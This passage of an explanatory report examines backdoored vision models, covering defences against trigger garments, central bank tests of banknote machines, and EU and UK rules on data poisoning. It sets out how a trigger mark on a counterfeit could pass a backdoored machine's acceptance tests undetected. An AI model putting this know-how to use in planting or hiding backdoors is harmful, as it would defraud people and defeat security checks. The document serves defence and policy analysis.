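| VOC | Faster R-CNN | 69.3% | 18.9% | 57.7% | 17.8% |
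| COCO | YOLOv5 | 99.9% | 25.4% | 99.5% | 26.2% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 81.7% | 28.0% | 76.1% | 21.3% |

In most cases, between a fifth and a quarter of attacks with the chessboard trigger still worked. When the developers used another trigger to simulate an attacker who knew about the defence, 24.4% to 56.4% of attacks still worked.

The voting step may explain part of the difference. It can remove a false box that appears in only a few copies, but the software reports a missing person only if they reappear in about ten of the 45. If the trigger survives in 40 copies, detecting the person in the other five is not enough.

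These attacks are hard to see in the mAP figures, because objects from only one of the 80 classes were vanishing. YOLOv5 on COCO scored 52.4% before the defence, when nearly every attack was succeeding, and 54.1% after it.

The developers also tested ODPure with parts left out. Without the restoration step, the disappearance attack on YOLOv5 succeeded 88.2% of the time on VOC and 94.5% on COCO, so damaging the images and voting did little by themselves. With restoration but only one kind of damage, a moderate blur, the rates were 37.4% on VOC and 30.0% on COCO, the latter not far from the full method's 25.4%. But they picked this blur because it had worked best against the chessboard, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose a blur this way.

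ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on a single NVIDIA RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 450 frames in that time, and someone could cross a gateway between two checks. The developers suggest using the method to clean training data, audit recordings, or verify selected images on a remote server. They expect a faster restoration model to cut the number of steps about tenfold, but even 1.5 seconds per image would be too slow to check every frame.

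### Whether ODPure would work on a real garment

ODPure depends on triggers being fragile. Its developers describe triggers as artificial patterns that natural photographs do not contain. They tested ODPure only on small patches added to existing photographs.

The bear T-shirt does not fit that description well. Ma and colleagues found that it worked despite movement, creased cloth, changes of angle and weak light, which are natural forms of the damage that ODPure applies on purpose. The shirt is also an ordinary product, so a restoration model trained on photographs of people in printed T-shirts might well restore it as faithfully as the wearer's face.

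Some evidence points the other way. The backdoor failed when the bear was out of sight. Ma and colleagues name distance and lighting as the most important influences, because both affect how clearly the camera records the shirt. Heavy blur might turn the bear into a pale smudge, and the restoration model might then fill in something else. This seems more likely at 10 metres, where the bear covers few pixels, than at two.

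Simple image changes defeat some disappearance attacks. Ma and colleagues mention an earlier attack, planted without changing any labels, that fails if the software randomly resizes each picture twice. But that attack relied on a delicate effect in the image, not on a garment.

Nobody seems to have published a test of ODPure on the T-shirt videos, although both the videos and the software are public. At 15 seconds per frame, one graphics card could process all 11,800 frames in about 49 hours. Until somebody runs this test, the success rates for small patches are not a good estimate of how ODPure would perform against clothing.

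### A guarantee for one small patch

ODPure's protection has been measured but not proven. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that can prove, for some objects, that no single patch of a given size could hide them.

ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blacks out first one side of each line, then the other. It runs an ordinary detector on the resulting 120 partly hidden images and on the original, then merges the duplicate boxes. If a person has a patch on their chest, blacking out everything below a line just above the patch may hide it and leave the head visible. A detector that can recognise a head by itself will then still report a person.

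To certify an object, the software considers every position the patch could take. For each one, it looks for a half-hidden picture that excludes the whole patch and still produces a good enough box around part of the object. If it finds one for every position, the attacker cannot hide that object, whatever the patch looks like, because the patch does not appear in that picture. In the main tests, the box only has to cover a tiny part of the object, which could be enough to set off an alarm but not to measure someone's height.

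Xiang and colleagues designed the method for adversarial patches. But their proof makes no assumptions about the detector, so it seems to apply also to a backdoor whose trigger fits inside the patch.

The next table shows the share of objects that the method certified against one square patch covering 1% of the picture. YOLOR is a one-stage detector, and Swin is a two-stage one.

| Photographs | Detector | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
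|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | Swin | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO | YOLOR | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | Swin | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

A T-shirt is worn on the body, so the last column applies, and at best the guarantee covers fewer than one object in four. The detector may still find many of the others. These percentages also come from test photographs in which people had already marked every object. Nobody can certify a live frame this way, because the calculation requires the person's location.

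The certified share also falls as a patch on the object grows. A square patch covering 1% of a 1920 by 1080 pixel picture has sides of 144 pixels, and the shirt of someone close to the camera would be larger than that. A shirt also spans the full width of the body, so a vertical line cannot separate it from its wearer, and the detector has to recognise the person from a head or a pair of legs.

The guarantee covers only one patch. If several people wear the trigger at once, a half that excludes the first shirt may contain the second. Xiang and colleagues tried combining two masks. On 200 photographs with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the picture, the method certified only 5.1% of objects when the patches were on the object. They checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of patch positions because there were too many to try them all. Each extra patch also multiplies the work,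 since forty single masks make 820 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself.

Against a single patch, ObjectSeeker is much more practical to run than ODPure. It lowers ordinary accuracy by only about one percentage point, and with eight graphics cards and some other speedups it can process 25 VOC images a second. It might also help against the umbrella backdoor, though Xiang and colleagues did not test this. That backdoor works only when both the umbrella and the person are in view, and a half-picture that leaves out the umbrella would show the detector an ordinary pair of legs.

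### Two detectors and the problem of shared mistakes

A site can also install a second detector and sound the alarm when either one finds a person. The benefit depends on how often they miss the same people:

Pr(both miss) = Pr(A misses) × Pr(B misses, given that A misses)

Suppose detectors A and B each miss 5% of visitors. If their mistakes are unrelated, B misses 5% of the people A misses, so both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of visitors, which is 25 in 10,000. If both were trained on the same poisoned images and miss only the visitors those images trained them to ignore, B misses everyone A misses. The pair then misses 5% of visitors, or 500 in 10,000, the same as one detector alone.

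Real pairs usually fall somewhere between the two. Both detectors may have trouble with people who crouch or wear dark clothes at night. If B misses 30% of the people A misses, the combined miss rate is 1.5%.

An ordinary test can measure this overlap for ordinary visitors but not for people wearing an unknown trigger. The following table assumes that a backdoored detector misses 99% of people wearing the trigger.

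| Visitor | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes, unrelated mistakes | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Trigger, only A has the backdoor | 99% | 5% | 4.95% |
| Trigger, both have the same backdoor | 99% | 99% | 98% to 99% |

The first and last rows could describe the same pair of detectors. A buyer might test them on thousands of ordinary visitors, find that only 0.25% got past both, and wrongly conclude that the detectors were independent.

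The buyer therefore has to examine how the two detectors were made to establish that they are independent. Different brand names are not enough, because two suppliers may start from the same public model, buy labels from the same firm or train with the same software package. A complete inventory of data and components would show such overlaps. If the detectors have no data or components in common, an attacker would have to tamper with both supply chains and plant triggers that work together.

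Sounding the alarm when either detector detects a person is safer than requiring both to agree, but it produces nearly the sum of both detectors' false alarms. Although requiring agreement would reduce false alarms, an attacker would then need a backdoor in only one detector. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the share of ordinary visitors missed would also rise from 5% with one detector to 9.75%.

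### Sensors that cannot see the shirt

Motion sensors, radar and thermal cameras measure different things from an ordinary camera. A common type of motion sensor reacts when something warm moves across its field of view. A simple one compares an electrical signal with a fixed threshold, so it has no trained network to hide a backdoor in, but it also can't tell a person from a fox. Radar detects movement and distance from reflected radio waves, so a cartoon on a shirt has practically no effect on it.

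These advantages shrink if the sensor passes its data to a trained detector. Researchers have planted backdoors in thermal detectors, and Ma and colleagues list a disappearance attack on detectors that use laser scanners. In that case, the second sensor needs a separate supplier and separate training data, just as a second camera does.

Suppose a camera's detector misses 99% of people wearing the trigger shirt, and a motion sensor misses 10% of intruders for reasons unrelated to their clothes. Together, they would miss 9.9% of intruders wearing the shirt. A cheap, mediocre sensor could do more against this attack than an excellent second detector trained on the same data as the first.

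The operator loses this benefit if the software cancels a motion alarm whenever the camera's detector finds no person. That rule reduces false alarms from foxes and moving branches, but it also lets the backdoor suppress the motion sensor's alarms. It is safer to let the camera add alarms but not cancel them, and to have a person check whenever the two disagree.

### Human review

A guard can still see the person in the bear shirt, but someone has to decide which videos the guard watches. If staff review a random 1% of clips, they have a 1% chance of seeing the one clip that shows an intruder.

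Reviewing disagreements is much more efficient. Suppose a site's motion sensors go off 150 times a night when the detector reports nobody. At ten seconds per clip, one guard could check them all in 25 minutes. Nearly all the clips will show animals, rain or headlights, and a bored reviewer may start to miss people. The manager can test for this by occasionally adding a recorded clip of a person.

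The reviewer needs the original video. Some systems store only the frames where the detector found something, or show operators a list of detections with thumbnails. A guard who relied on these would review only the people the backdoor did not hide.

People cannot review a self-driving car's decisions in time, so the car has to rely on other sensors to brake. With banknotes, there is often time to check them again. A shop or bank can count a sample of the cash by hand, or run it through a machine from another manufacturer, and compare the totals. This would reveal a marked note that the first machine had credited at the wrong value, provided the second machine does not use the same recognition model.

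## How central banks test banknote machines, and what the tests would miss

A bank in the euro area may not put a deposit machine into service until a national central bank has tested that type of machine with genuine and counterfeit notes. The examiners test one sample, and the result applies to every machine with the same hardware and software. The test is strict about known counterfeits, but a machine with a backdoor could pass it.

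The European Central Bank (2010) set the rules in Decision ECB/2010/14 and has since amended them, most recently in October 2025. It specifies the tests, and the national central banks of the euro countries carry them out. The ECB and these national banks form the Eurosystem.

### How a machine sorts euro notes

The European Central Bank's *Procedures for testing banknote handling machine types* cover nine categories of machine, five for customers and four for staff. A cash recycling machine pays out notes that other customers have deposited. It is probably the most exposed to a backdoor, because a counterfeit it accepts can go to the next customer without passing through another machine. A cash-in machine only takes deposits, and a combined cash-in machine pays out from a separate stock. The other customer machines check notes before dispensing them or exchanging them for coins. The staff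 machines range from sorters that only check whether notes are genuine to teller machines that also store cash and credit it to accounts.

A machine in any of these categories must physically separate suspect notes from good ones without an operator's help. These rules do not cover phone apps or devices that only signal that a note is suspect.

A machine that takes deposits has to put each note into one of these categories:

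| Category | What the machine has found | What happens to the note | Does the customer get the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not recognised | Wrong image or size, a large missing part, or a feeding error | The machine returns it | No |
| 2. Suspected counterfeit | Image and size recognised, but a security feature is missing or clearly wrong | The bank sends it to the authorities within 20 working days, with the account holder's details | No |
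| 3. Not clearly authenticated | Image and size recognised, but the machine cannot confirm every feature | The bank sends it to the national central bank within 20 working days | Possibly |
| 4a. Genuine and fit | Every check passed | The machine or bank can put it back into circulation | Yes |
| 4b. Genuine and unfit | Genuine, but too dirty or damaged | The bank returns it to the national central bank | Yes |

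Most notes in category 3 are simply worn. The machine has to keep notes in categories 2 and 3 even if the customer cancels the deposit.

The European Central Bank (2025) reports that a high percentage of suspected counterfeits in some countries also turn out to be genuine, so national central banks may now let banks run these category 2 notes through a second tested machine. If the second machine classifies a note as genuine, the bank must still send it to the national central bank and may not put it back into circulation. A backdoor in the second machine therefore could not return a counterfeit to the public, although the depositor would apparently get the money. The European Central Bank (2019) had already introduced a second pass for category 3 notes, because genuine notes stored with them were going to the central banks unnecessarily.

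### What a machine has to do to pass

The test deck contains genuine notes, counterfeits found in circulation and "additional documents", the European Central Bank's term for reproductions that imitate certain properties of euro notes. A national central bank can add counterfeits from its own country. The examiners test every denomination, series and feeding direction that the machine supports, and the Eurosystem updates the deck about every two months.

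| What the examiners test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Counterfeits and imitations | The machine sorts none of them as genuine |
| Counterfeits in machines that take deposits to an account | At least 90% go into category 2 or 3 |
| Genuine notes | At least 90% count as fit, and customer machines fail to recognise no more than 1% as genuine |
| Notes or feeding directions the machine does not support | The machine rejects them all |
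| Worn and damaged genuine notes | No more than 5% count as fit |
| Tracing, in customer machines | The machine links every category 2 and 3 note to the right account holder |

A machine fails the test if it accepts even one counterfeit. A deposit machine can still pass if it treats up to a tenth of the counterfeits as unrecognised objects and hands them back to the customer, who could try to spend them elsewhere.

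The European Central Bank warns that a test result applies only to the counterfeits in the deck that day. The warning is about new kinds of forgery, but the same limit applies to a known forgery with an unfamiliar mark.

### The published list and the time between tests

The European Central Bank's *Successfully tested types of banknote handling machine* lists only machines that have passed, and an entry expires after about a year unless the machine passes again. An entry comes off the list promptly if the machine fails a retest or its manufacturer refuses one.

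The 8 May edition of the European Central Bank's *Successfully tested types of banknote handling machine* (2026) lists the SR1000, a recycling machine made by the Italian company Sigma. A central bank tested it on 27 April with version 63 of the deck. The entry gives the exact hardware and software versions and also includes a second model, the SR2000.

Such paired entries are for "additional machines", which no central bank has tested. The manufacturer guarantees in writing that they have the same hardware and software as the tested machine. This saves a lot of repeated testing, but if somebody loaded a different recognition model into the additional machine, the guarantee would be wrong and no examiner could have noticed.

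Manufacturers must submit a machine for retesting after any update that affects its core functions, such as recognising genuine notes or separating counterfeits. The central banks can also call for a retest at other times. The requirement to retest after updates is sensible for honest changes, but somebody who secretly replaces a model will not submit the machine for a test.

The 2010 decision also sets rules for machines already in use. Banks must run them with the tested factory settings, unless they have agreed stricter ones with the central bank. They must report their machines' software versions every six months. Central bank staff may inspect machines without warning and take away notes the machines have processed. If they find a fault, they can set a deadline for correcting it and stop the bank from recirculating the affected denominations in the meantime.

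These powers would be useful once someone had discovered a backdoor. The reported software versions would help a central bank find other machines that might have the same backdoor, as a component inventory does for cameras.

### The Bank of England's framework

The Bank of England's *Framework for the Testing of Automatic Banknote Handling Machines* (2022) has the narrower purpose of checking that machines do not give value for counterfeits. Examiners feed in 20 or 40 genuine notes to confirm that the machine is set up correctly, but this part of the test has no pass mark.

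The counterfeit pack includes at least five notes from each of the classes that made up 90% of the counterfeits found in the previous 12 months, and at least one from every other class the Bank considers relevant. The Bank adds "artificial counterfeits", which it makes to simulate possible future threats. Since January 2024, every machine has had to reject both kinds without exception, a level the Bank calls its Silver standard.

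The Gold standard adds a minimum number and type of sensors. It has applied to new models since January 2024 but will not apply to older ones until January 2029. In 2026, an older machine can therefore meet all the requirements without the minimum sensors. The framework was still on the Bank of England's website in April 2026.

Since February 2021, manufacturers have been able to run the tests on their own premises, according to the Bank of England's *Testing automatic banknote handling machines*. The Bank lends them the counterfeits, and a manager or director signs for the results. If the Bank then asks to audit the machine, the manufacturer must deliver it within six weeks. High-speed sorters are exempt because they are too large to move. An audit would probably catch a manufacturer that had lied about the results, but not a backdoor, because the auditors would use the same kinds of note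 as the manufacturer.

The Bank publishes a list of approved models and software versions every month. Operators of cash machines and self-service checkouts must use listed equipment and software to comply with a code of conduct on dispensed notes, according to UK Finance (2023), the trade association for British banks. The euro area has a similar legal requirement. UK Finance's *Framework for the Testing of Automated Banknote Handling Machines* describes a separate but very similar scheme for Scottish and Northern Irish notes.

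### India's certification rule

India has moved from instructing banks towards certifying the machines themselves. Its central bank had earlier told banks to test their note-sorting machines every quarter and recalibrate them if necessary, according to Udayavani's *RBI ask banks to test note sorting machines on quarterly basis*. One advantage of those tests over a type test was that they covered the machines in the branches, not just a sample from the manufacturer.

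India's standards body published a standard for note sorting machines, IS 18663:2024, in March 2024. That October, the Reserve Bank of India told banks in its *Note Sorting Machines* circular to deploy only certified models from 1 May 2025. After several banks reported difficulties, it moved the date to 1 November 2025 in *Note Sorting Machines* (2025).

According to the Gazette of India (2025), an amendment to the standard took effect on 9 August 2025, and the unamended version remained valid until 8 February 2026. After that date, banks should therefore be deploying only models certified to the amended standard, unless the Reserve Bank has granted another extension.

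To help against backdoors, certification would have to cover more than a machine's performance on ordinary and counterfeit notes. For example, it could also cover how the manufacturer trained the recognition software or whether a branch still runs the certified version.

### Neural networks in cash machines

It is not publicly known how many cash machines contain a trained neural network. The European Central Bank's list gives software versions but not the recognition method, and the details the Bank of England publishes about each machine also omit the method.

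CI Tech Components, a Swiss company whose note-handling machines have passed the British test, says it supplies regular updates through a "Currency Template Download Portal". The Bank of England's framework also refers to a "template" for a genuine note. A template might be a table of permitted measurements or the weights of a neural network, so the term does not show whether the machines use neural networks.

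Researchers, including Pham and colleagues and Han and Kim, have built neural networks to check banknotes. Their prototypes make it plausible that commercial machines use neural networks too, but they are not evidence that any particular machine does.

The possible attacks depend on the method a machine uses to check banknotes. If engineers set fixed limits for each measurement, there is no training data to poison, but somebody with access to the software could still change a limit or add a hidden exception. Updates are a risk with any method, because a tampered file could reach many machines after they have passed their test.

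### One marked counterfeit in a recycling machine

Suppose a cash recycling machine does use a neural network to examine notes in visible light, and has separate infrared and magnetic sensors. A criminal deposits a counterfeit 50-euro note that looks right in visible light but lacks the strip that genuine notes show in infrared. A small mark on the note is the trigger.

If the machine has no backdoor, the network recognises a 50-euro note and the infrared check finds no strip. A missing security feature puts the note in category 2. The machine keeps it, the criminal gets no money, and the bank passes the account holder's details to the authorities.

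Suppose the visible-light network has a backdoor that makes it classify any marked note as genuine. The infrared sensor still finds no strip, so the note still goes into category 2. The backdoor makes no difference because this counterfeit would have passed the visible-light check anyway. At most, if the infrared reading is unclear, the note goes into category 3. The criminal may then be credited, but the counterfeit still goes to the central bank for examination.

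The result is different if the backdoor is in the software that makes the final decision. Suppose a second network receives the readings from all the sensors and chooses the category. The infrared sensor correctly detects that the strip is missing, but the network has learned to choose category 4a whenever the mark is present, regardless of the other readings.

| | No backdoor | Backdoor in the visible-light network | Backdoor in the final decision |
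|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared reading | No strip | No strip | No strip |
| Category | 2 | 2 | 4a |
| Does the criminal get the money? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the machine pay the note out again? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the machine link the note to the account? | Yes | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, the fraud would be hard to trace. The tracing rule covers only categories 2 and 3, so the machine does not have to record who deposited a note it classifies as genuine.

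The machine might then pay the counterfeit out to someone else, who deposits it at another bank. If that bank's machine has no backdoor, it will put the note in category 2. The innocent customer will lose 50 euros, and the authorities will receive that customer's details.

The same backdoor would do less damage in a cash-in machine, which does not pay notes out. If that machine checks only whether notes are genuine, another machine has to check their fitness before they can go back into a cash dispenser. The second machine might catch the counterfeit if it also checks whether notes are genuine and doesn't run the same backdoored software, but by then the criminal may have withdrawn the money.

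A backdoor could also make a machine misread the value of a genuine note. If only the visible-light network misread a marked 20-euro note as a 50, the other checks would look for the features of a 50. They would probably not find them all in the right places, and a size check would show that the note was too small. If the network that makes the final decision had a backdoor, it could ignore those results as well.

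### Why the machine would still pass its test

An acceptance test cannot expose the backdoor if no note in the test deck has the trigger. The rule that a machine may not accept a single counterfeit applies only to the notes in the deck. Feeding the same notes in every direction does not help either, because turning a note does not add the trigger mark to it.

Only a counterfeit with the criminal's mark could expose this backdoor. Real notes often have scribbles on them, and the examiners use damaged genuine notes to test fitness, so a test deck could contain the mark by accident. But the backdoor would then make the machine classify a genuine note as genuine, which is the correct result.

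The British rules make such an accident even less likely. A manufacturer that tests its own machine certifies on a Bank of England form that the counterfeits were undamaged and free from graffiti, tears, holes and tape. This makes sense in an ordinary test, because a machine might reject a torn counterfeit only because of the tear, but it also excludes any counterfeit with a trigger drawn on it.

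The fitness rules would not keep a marked note out of circulation either. The European Central Bank's *Minimum standards for automated fitness checking of euro banknotes* do not require machines to detect graffiti. A patch of dirt makes a note unfit only if it covers at least 9 by 9 millimetres of unprinted paper, or 15 by 15 millimetres of the printed area. Trained staff are supposed to remove notes with visible writing, but many notes go from one customer to the next without anyone looking at them.

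Other machines would find some of the marked counterfeits, and the Eurosystem could add one to the test deck at the next update. But this would happen only after criminals had used the trigger, and only if an examiner realised that the mark was more than a scribble and kept it on the test specimen.

### What would close the gap

Five measures would make a backdoor harder to hide or use. The published euro and British rules partly cover them, and the table gives the status of each.

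| Measure | Euro area | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing installed software with the tested version | Required by version number | Required by the code of conduct, by version number |
| Independent decisions by separate sensors | Not required | Minimum sensors required for Gold, but not independent decisions |
| Undisclosed counterfeits with added marks | Not required | Not required |
| Examination of training records | Not on the list of documents that manufacturers must provide | The list of technical information is not published |
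| Spot checks of accepted notes | Allowed, with no set number or frequency | Not part of the framework |

The software comparison is the closest to being in place. In the euro area, the user manual must explain how to find the machine's software version, and inspectors can compare it with the published list. But an attacker who replaces a model file can leave the version number unchanged. A central bank could detect such a replacement by recording a hash of the software at the test and comparing it with a hash of the installed files during an unannounced inspection. This would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the tested software.

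Separate sensor decisions would protect against a backdoor in any one model, including one that was there from the start. Let V, I and M be the results of the visible, infrared and magnetic checks, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A simple fixed rule would be

accept = V × I × M

For the marked counterfeit, a backdoor can change V to 1, but I is still 0, so the product is 0 and the machine does not accept the note. The rule has to be ordinary, signed program code, not another trained network. An attacker who could alter the models for all the sensors could still get a counterfeit accepted.

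Under the definition of category 2, a note with a missing feature is already a suspected counterfeit, which amounts to the same rule. But the definition prescribes only the result, and manufacturers can decide how the software reaches it. The pass marks may even give them a reason to combine the readings more flexibly. If each of the three checks wrongly fails 0.5% of genuine notes, and their errors are unrelated, the machine will reject about 1.5% of genuine notes, which is above the 1% limit for customer machines. At 0.3% per check, the total is about 0.9% and the machine passes. Letting each check reject a note on its own therefore requires more accurate sensors or a higher limit.

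Marked counterfeits would be easy to add to the test deck. An examiner could feed in a counterfeit, add a mark, and feed it in again. A machine might reasonably reject a genuine note because of a mark, but a mark should not make it accept a counterfeit. If that happened even once, it would justify an investigation. Marked genuine notes would be useful too, since a mark should never change a note's value.

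The central bank would have to keep these notes secret. The Bank of England lets manufacturers study its library of counterfeits and lends them the test packs. This helps honest engineers improve their machines, but it also shows a dishonest engineer which notes the backdoor must not react to. The Eurosystem can already add national counterfeits to a test, so adding a few secret notes would not change current practice much.

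An examiner who marks counterfeits at random is still unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. Suppose one in 1,000 of the marks an examiner might make would set off the backdoor. With 100 marked counterfeits, the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 1,000 it is about 63%, but few examiners would prepare that many for one machine. The Bank of England encourages manufacturers to lend it machines for extra tests during the year, and it could use those tests to try a few new marks at a time.

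Training records could expose tampering even when examiners cannot trigger the backdoor. Before a euro test, the manufacturer has to say which security features the machine checks and how, and how it can adapt the machine to new counterfeits, but the European Central Bank's list of required information does not mention training data. An examiner who had the records could ask where the images came from, who labelled them and what changed between two versions. This would matter most for updates, because the rules expect manufacturers to respond quickly to new counterfeits, and each response gives somebody another chance to add poisoned images.

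Spot checks are the only one of the five measures that examines the notes a machine has accepted. A central bank can already take processed notes from a bank and check them on its own premises. It should concentrate on category 4a, because unfit notes come back to it anyway and suspect notes already go to experts.

The size of the sample determines which frauds it would catch. Suppose a machine holds 100,000 notes that it has accepted as genuine and fit, and the central bank examines a random 1,000. If 20 of the 100,000 are counterfeits carrying the trigger, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If there are 200, the chance rises to about 87%. A criminal who used the trigger sparingly might escape notice for a long time, and a recycling machine may already have paid out some of the counterfeits before the inspectors arrive. The central bank also has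 to examine the sample with equipment that does not use the suspect software.

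## Testing and certifying systems that must detect people

Unlike a bank installing a new deposit machine, a company usually needs no official test to install a camera that detects people. EU law treats detectors very differently depending on their use, even though the same model could sound the alarm in a warehouse, stop a driverless forklift truck or guard an army base.

### What the AI Act requires

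Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems that the Act calls high-risk to be accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission's explanatory page, *Article 15*, lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that suppliers must guard against. A labelling firm that left out the boxes around people in a blue shirt would be poisoning data. In the Act, model poisoning means tampering with a pre-trained component that a developer then uses in training, for example by hiding the same backdoor in a public model.

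The article describes the threat in specific terms but sets no test or pass mark, and it requires measures against poisoning only "where appropriate". It mainly covers unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system, which fits a dishonest labelling firm better than a supplier that hides a backdoor in its own product.

Suppliers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but that figure could be true even if the system had a backdoor.

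The table shows how the Act treats different uses of a person detector.

| Use | High-risk under the AI Act? | When a rule on poisoning applies |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder alarm in a shop or warehouse | Usually not | No date |
| Intruder alarm at a waterworks or power supplier | Possibly | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting people for border control | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Camera that stops a machine near people | Possibly, but machinery law will set the requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
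| Exclusively military system | Outside the Act | No date |

### Intruder alarms

A detector can be high-risk because Annex III of the EU AI Act lists its use, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I. Annex III covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. An intruder alarm only has to detect that somebody is there, so it normally falls outside the high-risk rules.

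Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to detect people in border control. It also includes safety components used in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An intruder detector at a waterworks might be such a component. However, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk.

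The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The supplier determines that purpose, so a camera sold only for counting visitors would not have a safety function, even if a site used it to look for intruders. But the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, so a supplier can't always avoid the rules by leaving safety out of a product's stated purpose.

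The Omnibus also postponed Article 15. The article now applies to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to safety components of products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being in place on time.

Some detectors will be exempt from the requirements even after those dates. A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, provided its design doesn't change significantly. A detector first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to a private waterworks in 2030 without any evidence about poisoning. It is not entirely clear whether retraining the network on new images would count as a significant design change.

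The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which would include a networked camera in a shop. A high-risk system that meets this law's security requirements also satisfies the security part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers the same points. The declaration might show that nobody can replace the model file on the camera, but not that the training images were sound.

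### Machines that must stop near people

A driverless forklift truck might use a camera to stop when somebody steps in front of it. If a backdoor made its person detector miss people wearing a certain uniform, the truck could run into them. The EU Machinery Regulation will apply to new machines of this kind from 20 January 2027.

The Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must also be able to show which safety software it is running and record changes to that software. These rules help against an attacker who replaces the model file after sale, but do much less against poisoned training data.

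Under the AI Act, a detector in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. This wording clearly covers a model that continues to learn in use. Most person detectors have fixed weights after training, so whether it covers them depends on how authorities interpret it.

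The Omnibus moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should therefore not need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The European Commission has to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They are supposed to reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, so a rule on poisoning should apply to machines by then. Before that, the Machinery Regulation may apply for about 18 months without such a rule.

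### Military systems

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. If a manufacturer sells the same camera to an army and to a water company, the civilian use can still fall under the Act. An army that buys a detector made only for its own bases has to rely on national rules and its contract with the supplier.

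The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for realistic tests against opponents who take practical countermeasures, and for new tests after software changes. A garment that hides its wearer would be an obvious countermeasure to include. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover every camera at a gate, and it doesn't specify how many garments to try or how to look for a backdoor.

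The AI Act exempts military systems, whose users may have the most to fear from tampering because foreign intelligence services have more time and money than burglars. Armed forces can set stricter requirements than the Act does, but outsiders usually can't check whether they have, because publishing detailed test results would help an enemy.

### What evidence the standards ask for

Suppliers need more precise guidance than Article 15 gives, and a technical standard can provide it. If a supplier follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

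The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard for the security of high-risk AI. Their draft, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), appeared in May 2026. It was open for public comment until 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN's listing, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). A final vote normally follows, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards that skips this vote if the response is positive. The standards bodies would then address any comments in the next version.

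The draft calls for suppliers to document their system's vulnerabilities, the threats and risks it faces, and the protective measures and tests they have used. It has separate sections on preventing, detecting and responding to data poisoning and model poisoning. It also covers acceptance criteria and when tests are due during a system's life. The section on poisoning tests is less than a page long, so it probably leaves the choice of triggers to the supplier. If a recommended technique isn't reasonably attainable, the supplier can use another and justify it in the documentation.

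A second standard is already complete. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It covers AI systems generally, not only high-risk ones, so the maker of an ordinary intruder alarm could use it. The next table lists the evidence that would help most against a backdoor.

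| Evidence | Status in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|
| An audit trail for datasets and models | Required |
| Hashes of model components supplied to others | Required |
| A record of where public training data came from | Required |
| A security test before release | Required |
| New evaluation of a ready-made model before use | Required |
| Independent security testers | Recommended |
| A new security test after a major update | Recommended |
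| Analysis of logs for unexpected behaviour | Recommended |

A supplier can therefore comply by testing its own detector once and making a good case for not repeating the test after an update. ETSI also acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. That is a good reason to keep records, but a buyer who relied on them alone would learn about a backdoor only after somebody else had found it.

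### How the UK tested intruder detection

The UK's Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) is a useful model for a day of testing in front of a camera, which neither standard describes. The Home Office launched it in 2006 to assess software that analyses security video, and its 2011 guide explains the method in detail.

The Home Office collected three sets of footage for each kind of task, generally about 24 hours per set. Manufacturers could use one set for training and another to test their own software. Officials kept the third private and used it for the real evaluation. In the intruder scenario, the camera filmed an empty strip between two security fences, and the software had to sound an alarm whenever a person entered.

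The footage was difficult. Its index includes people walking, running, crawling, rolling or carrying a ladder. It also includes rain, snow, fog, darkness, foxes, rabbits, insects on the camera, and moments when the camera switched between colour and black and white.

The index has no entry for clothing, so an examiner could not have used it to sort the misses by garment, though the intruders may have worn different clothes. Other i-LIDS scenarios did record what people wore. The abandoned-bag scenario recorded whether the owner was dressed smartly or casually, and the scenario for following a person between cameras had entries for dress, colour and bags. The designers seem to have considered clothing important for describing or following people, but not for detecting them.

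The score combined recall r, the share of intrusions that caused an alarm, with precision p, the share of alarms that were genuine:

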